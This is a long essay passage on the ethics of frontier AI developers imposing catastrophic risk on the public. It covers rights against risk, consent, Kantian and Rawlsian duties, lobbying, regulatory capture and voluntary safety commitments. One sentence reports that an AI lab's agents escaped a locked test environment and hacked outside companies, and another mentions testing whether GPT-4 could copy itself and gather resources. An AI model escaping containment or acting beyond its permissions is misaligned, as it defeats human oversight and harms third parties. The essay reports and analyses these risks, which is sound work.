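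*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) argues that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us, without claiming that the risk itself makes the victim's life worse. The argument is that such a right explains many things people already believe, such as why Russian roulette wrongs its target even when the chamber is empty, why a researcher needs consent before exposing someone to radiation, and why people may use force to stop some dangerous acts before any harm occurs. On this view, the developer in the review case would infringe 8 billion people's rights on the day of release, even if no disaster follows.

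### A right that would forbid driving

If imposing any risk on other people infringes their rights, then driving to work does too. Holm calls this the "Paralysis Problem" in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, and examines two responses. Rights theorists can say that only risks above some threshold infringe rights, or accept that people may sometimes infringe a right if they compensate for it.

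McCarthy rejects the threshold. In his example, a man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. A threshold between the two figures would protect the neighbour but nobody on the river, although the expected number of deaths is one for the river and 0.00001 for the pond. The people in the review case are in the same position as those on the river, but there are 8,000 times as many of them.

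McCarthy's own answer is that rights aren't absolute. Someone who will die without a drug may take a little from an absent neighbour who has plenty, but must compensate the neighbour afterwards. This duty suggests that taking the drug was permissible but still infringed a right. McCarthy thinks that the greater the burden on the right-holder, the more good an act must do to justify the infringement. Driving imposes a tiny burden on each passer-by, so ordinary convenience justifies it, while in normal circumstances no amount of good would justify exposing someone to intense radiation. He also thinks that many people's claims can combine into a stronger constraint, though he admits that philosophers understand this poorly. If they do combine, $3 billion in profit can't justify infringements whose burdens add up to $80 billion.

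Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, objects that this makes rights too easy to override. Making toast carries perhaps a one in a billion chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If making toast infringes the neighbour's right, then wanting toast is enough to justify infringing a right. And if only the probability of harm mattered, playing Russian roulette on the neighbour with a revolver picked from a huge number, only one of them loaded, would be as acceptable as making toast. McCarthy says that the player intends the risk and the cook doesn't. Smith replies with the case of a man with a broken toaster who plays the game because somebody offers him toast for it. The man doesn't want to endanger anyone, but his act is hardly better.

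Smith's solution is to redefine risk. If a toaster fire kills a neighbour, people look for an explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If a revolver with a bullet in it kills someone, nobody needs a further explanation, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers. Smith calls the second outcome normal and argues that we have a right against acts that have harm to us among their normal outcomes, however improbable that harm is.

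It isn't obvious whether a frontier model is more like the revolver or the toaster. If disaster would require a theft, a malicious user and the simultaneous failure of several well-tested safeguards, people would ask how it could have happened. But if training can produce a dangerous system and the developer doesn't know whether it has done so this time, a disaster would need little explanation. On Smith's view, even reducing the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then fail to satisfy the right, because it would be like adding more empty revolvers. A review would satisfy the right only if it changed the kind of danger, for instance by finding out what was wrong with the model and fixing it.

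This may be too demanding, since few engineers fully understand how a new technology could fail. Still, it is a good reason for a developer to want more from a review than a lower risk estimate.

### Risk as part of a fair exchange

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered another way to avoid paralysis. He argued that everyone has a right not to be put in danger by others, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A driver endangers the people along the road, but most of them are allowed to drive too, and they depend on deliveries and ambulances. On his view, a large total benefit to other people does not justify the risk unless each person exposed also gets a fair return.

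Nozick discussed a similar idea from the legal scholar Charles Fried, that people would trade the right to impose normal risks on one another. He objected that a child killed by such a risk never receives a comparable benefit. The objection applies to Hansson too, but it is stronger against the developer. In the review case, only the owners gain from an early release, and the 8 billion people at risk have no similar power to endanger the owners for profit.

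A developer could say that the relevant system in Hansson's test is technological progress as a whole, which has made most people healthier and richer, while someone at risk could say it is the release of unreviewed models. Nozick noticed the same difficulty in classifying actions, since Russian roulette can be described as "having fun" and running a dangerous factory as "earning a living". Hansson's test needs a reasonably narrow description of the system, because otherwise one good invention would excuse every reckless one. People can have both technical progress and safety reviews, so the benefits of progress in general don't make skipping this review part of a fair exchange.

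### The taxi and the rising bridge

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström applied these questions to frontier developers in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the day before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A canal bridge has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car.

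Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5. He notes three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are much larger, with 8 billion lives at risk and benefits for many millions of customers. The taxi driver, unlike Altman, asked for consent. Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger obligation to hold back than the driver has.

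The difference in stakes is the least convincing of these, because the benefits grow along with the danger. The jump is a terrible bet, since a passenger with 40 years left who takes a 1% chance of death loses nearly five months of expected life to save five minutes. A useful model could be a much better bet. But permission matters even when the odds are good. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the jump were the best hope of saving him, the driver should still ask the other two.

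Häggström then asks how small the risk would have to be for him to accept it. He wouldn't object to a one in 10^30 chance, since crossing a street might start a chain of events that ends in a world war. But a one in a million chance that GPT-5 kills everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". The review case also has 8,000 expected deaths, but from a much larger chance of a much smaller disaster.

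Häggström doesn't treat the 8,000 expected deaths as decisive. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slight chance of infinite reward should govern how one lives, and decision theorists have never agreed on when such calculations are valid. If one also counts the 10 million billion people who might live on Earth in the future, the one in a million risk comes to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström prefers to leave future people out, because the danger to people now alive is reason enough. He puts the actual risk in double-digit percentages and says that developers should have to show that it is small before they deploy a model. Many people would dispute his estimate, but if people have a right not to be endangered, it is harder to dispute that developers bear the burden of proof, since a person who wants to cross a boundary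 normally has to justify it.

### The Faust parameter

According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2023) uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, arguing that many other things could wipe humanity out and that AI might save us from them.

A 2% chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson's reason is a serious one, but it would justify a 2% risk only if AI lowered the other risks by more than 2 percentage points. A Faust parameter also describes the risk that one person would accept, but a developer that acts on a parameter of 2% imposes that risk on everyone, including people whose own parameter is zero.

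Häggström warns against applying the 2% limit to each release separately. If 2% is acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and for every rival's models too. The chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98^35, or about 0.49, so extinction would be more likely than not. If 2% is instead the limit for all 35 together, each release may carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700, and somebody has to divide that allowance among the companies.

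The calculation treats the risk of each release as independent of the others. If any hidden flaw would be common to all the models, a few releases without disaster are some evidence that the rest are safe, and the total risk grows more slowly. But later models are also more capable, which could make the total risk grow faster. In the review case, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each time, a disaster becomes more likely than not after 693 releases. Five companies that each release two models a year would reach that number in about 69 years.

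Häggström finds one precedent for staking everything in this way. Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, after the test, so it is better evidence that doubts remained than of what officials had read beforehand. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The report said that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and OpenAI released the model while also saying that the risks needed more research.

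Physicists now know that the first nuclear test could not have ignited the atmosphere, and no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-4. Neither fact shows that the decision to go ahead was right, just as getting home safely doesn't show that a drunk driver was right to drive. The physicists, however, had a calculation that firmly indicated the atmosphere would not ignite, while AI developers have mostly had test results from systems they don't fully understand.

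### Why medical consent does not scale

In medicine, a doctor may impose a serious risk if the patient understands it and agrees. A patient who refuses doesn't have the operation, and other patients can still have theirs. But one person's refusal of a model release must either stop the release for everyone or have no effect. If any refusal could stop a release, and only one person in a million refused, about 8,000 people worldwide could each block it.

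Häggström takes this point from a 2006 paper by Hansson. Giving everyone a veto would end almost every large project, including those that have made people richer. Anything less "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and Hansson thinks it shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström mentions geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, as perhaps the closest parallel, since it too could affect everybody.

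McCarthy's theory has a weaker requirement that can work when very many people are at risk. Even when the good an act would do is enough to justify it, the person acting should normally seek, though not necessarily obtain, the consent of those at risk, unless asking would be unduly onerous. A company can't ask 8 billion people, but it can publish its test results and allow time for objections before it releases a model, and neither is very onerous.

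### Democratic approval

Häggström's alternative is collective consent. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. AI has since become an election issue in the United States, but Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk from an American model.

Majority approval also differs from permission. If three of the four people in the taxi vote to jump, the fourth can reasonably say that the others have no right to gamble with a life that isn't theirs. Democracies do impose risks on outvoted minorities, for example by raising a speed limit, and most people think this is legitimate. It helps that voters bear the same risk and can reverse the decision at the next election. An AI catastrophe could leave nobody able to do so, so a narrow majority seems a weak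 basis for taking that risk.

The best-known demand for public approval is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

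In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers complain that companies pursue superintelligence without "broad public consent". The statement itself asks for "buy-in", a looser word, and doesn't say which public has to give it, by what majority or through what procedure. A comment on plex's 2025 forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* cites a poll in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Such figures are strong evidence that developers lack public approval, but even a favourable poll wouldn't amount to consent, because answering a survey question doesn't authorise anyone to do anything.

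The statement's requirement of scientific consensus as well as public approval is easier to defend, because voters can't meaningfully accept a danger they don't know about, and scientists who agree that a danger is small have no authority to accept it for everyone else. But the statement covers only superintelligence, so a developer could comply fully and still skip the review on a less capable model.

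AI companies have sometimes said that they want public control. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a polemic against the industry, recalls Altman saying in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. The essay complains that this never happened and that companies never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. The second complaint proves little, since inventors usually need the public's permission only when their product endangers people who don't buy it.

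### Whether using AI counts as consent

A developer might say that people consent by using its products. Locke argued similarly that anyone who enjoys a country's protection, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

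The reply is even stronger for frontier AI. Cancelling a subscription doesn't reduce the danger a person faces, so keeping one isn't evidence that they accept it. Using a chatbot to draft letters doesn't mean agreeing to the release of a later, more dangerous model, especially if the user has never heard what its tests found. A user also can't consent for anyone else, just as an airline passenger who accepts some risk of a crash doesn't accept it on behalf of people living under the flight path.

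Using AI affects what counts as a fair exchange. Someone whose work AI has made easier gets some return for the risk, and may have a weaker complaint than someone who gets none. But this argument rests on benefit, so if it succeeds, it does so whether or not the person consented to the risk.

### What the UN principles ask of companies

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which hold companies responsible even where states fail to act, turn a version of the rights view into practical steps. Under them, a company should prevent harm it may cause as well as stop harm it is already causing. To do that, it should assess the actual and potential effects of its work on human rights, act on what it finds, check whether its measures work and tell people how it is addressing those effects.

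A company judges the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone could put it right. When the company can't address every harm at once, it should begin with the most severe. Eight million deaths would rank near the top on all three criteria. The commentary adds that good works elsewhere don't offset a failure to respect rights. A developer that funds malaria research can't count the lives saved by that research against the lives it endangers, though it is less clear whether this also rules out counting lives that the risky model itself would save.

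The principles require a company to consult the groups its work may affect, but not to get their consent. Where consultation isn't possible, the company should consider alternatives such as consulting independent experts. A company can't consult all 8 billion people at risk, so the principles come close to recommending an outside safety review. They don't require one, because they let a company assess its risks using internal expertise, external expertise or both.

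UN bodies have begun to apply the principles to AI. In 2023 B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, published a list of the risks of generative AI, arranged by the human right each one threatens. In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reported to the Human Rights Council on how states and companies should follow the principles when they buy and use AI systems. This approach makes a developer's customers share some of the responsibility, since they can ask how a model was tested before they pay for it.

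The principles set no threshold for the chance of mass death a company may impose. A developer that followed them in the review case would have to look for the danger, try to remove it and tell people about it. Whether it could then release a model with a remaining 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster would still be a matter of judgement.

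## The duty to help bring just law about

Someone has to decide whether the danger that remains after a review is low enough. Immanuel Kant thought that private people, however conscientious, have no authority to settle such questions for everyone else. He held that people who can't avoid affecting one another have a duty to set up public law.

### Kant on rights without a state

In *The Science of Right*, Kant looked for the principles behind every law that a legislature could enact. He began with freedom, the one right he thought people have from birth, and defined it as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", so far as everyone can have the same freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*, he refused to base the state on its citizens' welfare, because he thought a ruler who imposes a view of happiness on them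 treats them like children.

People have this freedom without any government. But they also need to claim things outside their own bodies, and each claim limits what others may do. If a farmer fences a field in a country with no government, neighbours who never agreed to it can no longer graze sheep there. If they dispute the boundary, no judge can settle it, and the farmer's opinion counts for no more than theirs. The farmer also has no assurance that they will respect the fence. Above all, one person has no authority to impose a new duty on everyone else. Kant thought that only a will shared by everyone could do so, which requires a legislature, courts and a power to enforce their decisions.

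Until these exist, the farmer's right is provisional. The farmer may keep the field and defend it, as long as this is compatible with the future legal order, and may press the neighbours to help create that order. It is wrong for the farmer to refuse to join them. Hobbes wanted people to leave the state of nature because it is dangerous, but Kant thought they would have to leave it even if they were all well-meaning, because well-meaning people also disagree about boundaries.

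A frontier developer is already subject to a state's laws, so the argument applies only where public law has gaps. In the review case, no statute determines how much risk the developer may impose, and no legislature represents both the developer and most of the 8 billion people at risk. Kant thought that relations between states, and between people of different states, also had to come under law.

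His argument adds a concern about dependence that calculations of expected deaths leave out. A developer that does the review and judges the remaining risk acceptable behaves far better than one that skips it, but the people at risk still depend on its good will, like tenants whose kind landlord could evict them at any moment. So even a careful developer has a reason to want a rule written by someone else.

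The argument applies better to property in land than to lethal danger. For Kant, people's right to their own lives is part of their inborn freedom, so unlike the farmer's right to his field, it isn't provisional. A developer therefore can't treat other people's safety as unsettled until a legislature acts. It is still unsettled how small a risk must be before a developer may impose it, and the developer's own claim to run its model is provisional.

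### Rawls's natural duty of justice

John Rawls gave this idea a form that applies more easily to a particular person or company. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes natural duties, which bind people whatever they have promised or accepted. One of them, the natural duty of justice, requires people to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. It also requires them to help establish just arrangements that do not exist yet, at least when they can do so without too much burden on themselves.

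Rawls argued that people choosing principles in his imagined situation would want this duty to bind everyone automatically, because each could then be more confident that the others would do their share. Dworkin's objection to hypothetical agreement applies here too. But the reasons for the choice are fairly strong, since people without just institutions have no reliable protection from one another.

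The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended a version of the duty using Kant's argument. Tunick (1998), in *The Scope of Our Natural Duties*, doubts that we need such a duty. Waldron imagines a rich playboy who bribes a foreign country's judges for fun. The playboy has no ties to that country, so Waldron concludes that everybody has a duty not to undermine justice anywhere. Tunick replies that if a bribed judge frees a gangster who sells poisoned drugs, the playboy's wrong is causing avoidable harm. Likewise, a New Zealander visiting France must not commit murder there because murder is wrong, whether or not French institutions are just.

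If Tunick is right, a developer that bribes legislators to kill a bill on safety reviews mainly wrongs the people it puts in more danger. That seems a better description than an offence against justice. But the duty to avoid harm doesn't cover every case. Suppose a developer already reviews all its own models, and a bill would make its four rivals do the same. The developer harms nobody by ignoring the bill, yet Rawls's duty gives it a reason to help pass it.

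Tunick's objection that the duty is ambiguous is harder to answer. In 1985 French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in a New Zealand harbour, and French officials then obstructed the investigation. Waldron thought many people would call the obstruction wrong. Tunick points out that the officials believed they were defending France's right to test nuclear weapons, so they might not have agreed that they were obstructing justice. A duty to promote just law gives little guidance to people who disagree about which law is just, as developers and their critics often do.

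### Hsieh's extension to business

Rawls had citizens and governments in mind. Nien-hê Hsieh, a business ethicist at Harvard, extended Rawls's ideas to multinational companies in two articles in *Business Ethics Quarterly*. In 2004 Hsieh argued that such companies sometimes have to take on part of the duty to assist poorer societies, which Rawls had given to governments. In 2009 he argued that companies operating in countries without well-ordered institutions have a responsibility to promote them, and he based that responsibility on the duty not to cause harm.

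On this view, companies rely on other people's institutions to keep their ordinary business from hurting anyone. A chemical plant in a country with inspectors and working courts gets warnings when it does something dangerous, and its neighbours can sue. Without inspectors and courts, even a well-run plant can ruin people who have no remedy, so helping to build those institutions is part of running the plant safely.

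This is a better starting point for frontier developers than a general duty to improve the world. It explains why a developer has to do more about AI law than a bakery does. Rawls's cost limit also excuses much less for a company whose own product creates the danger, because the limit protects people who are asked to help with a problem they didn't make.

Hsieh considered the objection that a foreign company should not shape another country's politics. One reply is that a company can support courts and inspectors without choosing the policies they enforce. This reply is more convincing for courts, which most people want, than for AI rules, whose whole content is in dispute. Another worry is that companies already have too much influence, and telling them they have a duty to promote just law may encourage them to use more of it. Friedman would presumably add that executives would be spending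 the owners' money on this.

The comparison with host countries is also imperfect. California and Washington have working legislatures and courts but lack a rule for developers, so the duty is narrower. The developer needs to help an existing legislature do its job, which is less presumptuous than building one.

### Letting legislators decide

At a minimum, a developer should not obstruct or distort lawmaking. Rawls's cost limit doesn't excuse doing so, because he applied it only to the duty to help create new arrangements. For example, a company that defeats a good bill by lying about its model can't justify the lie by saying that the truth would have cost it $3 billion.

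A developer can oppose a bill without obstructing it, and legislators often need to hear what is wrong with a proposal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, and set them out in two public letters, where legislators could read his reasons and reject them.

Campaign money is more troubling. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe Leading the Future, a super PAC (which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) whose backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. It had raised over $100 million, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which would require developers to publish safety plans. The group argued publicly that the bill would slow American progress,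 and voters were free to judge that argument. But a multimillion-dollar campaign against one sponsor also gives other legislators reason to fear that backing a safety bill might make them targets, whatever the bill's merits.

An affiliated group spent $10 million on advertisements for a single federal rule that would override state laws. A company could support such a rule in good faith, since complying with fifty different sets of rules would be a real burden.

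Lobbying records are harder to interpret. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined federal lobbying of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) totals the companies' own disclosures at $5.79 million, including $2.11 million from Anthropic and $1.53 million from OpenAI. The companies use different accounting methods, so an exact comparison is impossible. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

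POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore seems to have overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Lobbying disclosures list topics, such as OpenAI's contacts about cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, but not which position the lobbyists took. A company could let the public check its position by publishing what it asked legislators to change.

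### Telling legislators what they need to know

In the review case, only the developer knows that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Without that information, legislators could not write a sensible rule and might not even know that they needed one.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he believes it is his "duty as an AI leader" to keep being transparent about the risks. He also gave a practical reason for starting with disclosure, based on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company that fixes a list of requirements too early, he wrote, is likely to put 95% of its effort into items that turn out to matter little. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, including California's SB 53, and called for binding rules in June 2026.

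Disclosure passes the cost test easily, because the developer has already run the tests and only has to report them. The news might cut the company's market value by billions, but this loss shouldn't count for much, because owners have no right to a price that depends on buyers not knowing about the danger. Some details would help attackers, but the developer can give those to officials in private.

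### Supporting rules that bind oneself

In the June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test each model for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government to have the power to block any that posed unacceptable risks. By November he was proposing a law that would also put independent evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI could help build its own successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

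Speaking up for such a law costs little. Anthropic spent less than a thousandth as much on federal lobbying in the third quarter as the $3 billion that the hypothetical review would cost. The law itself would cost a developer money, but less than taking the same precautions alone, because its rivals would also have to wait and couldn't use the delay to take its customers. Under Rawls's limit, a profitable developer has hardly any excuse for staying silent.

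Which law to support is much less clear. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports the opposite criticism of Amodei's plan, that it wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first. If he believes that, justice doesn't require him to back the ban, but it does require him to argue against it honestly and to accept it if Congress passes it.

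### Keeping later rules possible

Some choices take a decision away from future legislators. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anybody can copy them and the developer can't recall the copies. A law passed a year later to require safety reviews would come too late for that model. Kant's condition on provisional rights applies well here, because a developer that takes that decision away from legislators isn't preparing for public law.

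Other preparations take years. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

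The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to agree on than an actual slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, defended the request by arguing that without preparation, companies and governments would be unable to coordinate or would have to use much worse methods. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said it hoped to contribute. Helping to build this ability is close to what Rawls's duty requires, because a government can't really enact a limit on the pace of AI development if it can't tell whether companies are complying.

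Keeping test records costs almost nothing, but outside evaluators cost more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as one. For a company worth $1 trillion, like the invented developer, $200 million a year is 0.02% of its value. Delay is a heavier burden. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the cost limit excuses a developer from anything, it is from long delays whose only purpose is to allow time for a law that may never come. It doesn't excuse skipping a delay that makes the developer's own model safer, because the reason for that delay is the danger to other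 people.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the access its employees have, and asked democratic governments to help companies agree on limits and to seek coordination with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes Sam Altman promising that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, while Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

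Critics suspected a different motive, regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had told the companies to slow down without asking permission, applied the term to Amodei's November proposals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs that big companies can absorb and small ones can't.

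If the rules cost every developer $50 million a year, for example, a company with $50 billion in revenue would lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would lose half. The large company might gain more from the start-up closing than it spends on compliance. The American Conservative adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei favours, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but legislators would still have good reason to let someone other than the companies choose the evaluators.

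The best reply is that small developers would be exempt. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June proposal applies only to developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The start-up in the example would pay nothing. A developer just above the revenue threshold would pay 10% of its revenue, so the objection still has some force there, and a gradual scale of obligations would help.

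Exempting small developers also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and modify. A legislator who removes every advantage for large companies may therefore leave some dangerous models outside the law.

Sacks's own remarks also weaken the charge. In the September post, which Townhall reproduces, he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly that could simply agree not to build superintelligence, and he also accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. A private agreement between the two leading companies looks more like a cartel than a statute does. On Kant's view, such an agreement is also worse in principle, because two companies would be deciding for everyone, while a legislature at least answers to voters.

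Carney (2026) argues more sharply, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, that companies don't need to capture rules they originated. A proposal can be sound even if its author profits from it, as when a maker of seat belts campaigns for compulsory seat belts, but the profit is a reason to get the evidence from someone else. A developer that wants just law, and not merely the law it proposed, should be willing to support changes to its proposal that cost it money, such as the use of an evaluator it didn't pick. Whether Anthropic would do so is unknown because Congress hasn't yet offered it the choice.

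### Whether supporting a law is enough

A developer might campaign for compulsory reviews while releasing its own model without a review. It could compare itself to a rich person who votes for higher taxes but doesn't send the government extra money. Most people don't call that hypocrisy, since one person's gift would barely affect the budget and wouldn't make other rich people contribute.

A better comparison is a driver who speeds past a school every morning while campaigning for a speed limit there. The review lowers expected deaths from the developer's own model by 7,200, so the developer has a reason to do it whether or not the law requires it. Rivals may respond in ways that reduce the benefit, but that is a separate problem.

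A developer can both campaign for a law requiring reviews and review its own model, so the campaign's benefits don't justify skipping the review. A consequentialist could still argue that the campaign does more good. If all five developers had equally dangerous models, the law would prevent 36,000 expected deaths, so a campaign that made it 25 percentage points more likely would prevent 9,000, which is more than the developer's own review would. But the people endangered by the developer's model could fairly object that campaigning doesn't make that model any safer for them. Similarly, under the UN principles, companies can't offset harm with good works.

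Amodei says that laws take time, so companies "can and should" set standards together in parallel, according to the Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Similarly, the accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September includes a commitment to controls and outside audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

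Sacks was right about this part of the dispute when he warned that making a preferred law a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. A company that believes its next model is too dangerous to release has as strong a reason to hold it back before a law passes as after. At the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen could point to no new laws.

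## Duties from promises and professional roles

A company can acquire new duties without legislation by making promises. Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts doesn't apply to promises, because the company actually agreed. Frontier developers have made many public commitments since 2023, some of which bear directly on the review case.

### Why a promise binds

Suppose a neighbour promises on Monday to drive a patient to hospital on Friday. Scanlon, who also applies his test of reasonable rejection to promises, thinks the assurance the promise gives binds the neighbour. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he considers someone who deliberately leads another person to expect that they will do something, knowing that the other person wants to be sure of it. If both understand this, the first person must do it unless the other releases them or they have a special justification. People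 have strong reasons to want such assurance, and the rule burdens promisers little because nobody has to promise.

A rival account bases the duty on reliance. The patient may have turned down another lift because of the promise, and the neighbour would be to blame for that loss. On this view, a neighbour who cancels on Tuesday and pays for a taxi has done enough. On Scanlon's view, the neighbour still owes the lift, because the patient wanted the matter settled, and a warning and a taxi fare don't settle it.

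Both accounts have awkward cases. If the patient had no other offers and made no plans, the patient lost nothing by relying on the promise, yet breaking it still seems wrong. And a neighbour who has broken the last ten promises can't really assure anyone, but it would be strange if that record made the eleventh promise less binding.

A company's promise must be made to somebody, because only that person can release the company from it. That person must have accepted the promise, or at least not rejected it. If the company reserved a right to revise the promise, it may have promised less than people thought.

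### What companies promised governments

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Among other things, the companies promised to test new models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force.

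On either account these look like promises. The White House asked for them and announced them, and the text included no general right to withdraw. The word "voluntary" doesn't change this, because a promise made voluntarily is still binding. A later administration could perhaps release the companies, but they couldn't do so on their own. In the review case, a developer that had signed would owe some outside testing, though the text doesn't say how long the tests should last or what to do about bad results.

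In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more followed. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, so a company with high thresholds could keep its promise and still take large risks.

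In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments on what each had disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since it might guard its weights well and disclose nothing, but it does mean the public can't tell whether the promise was kept.

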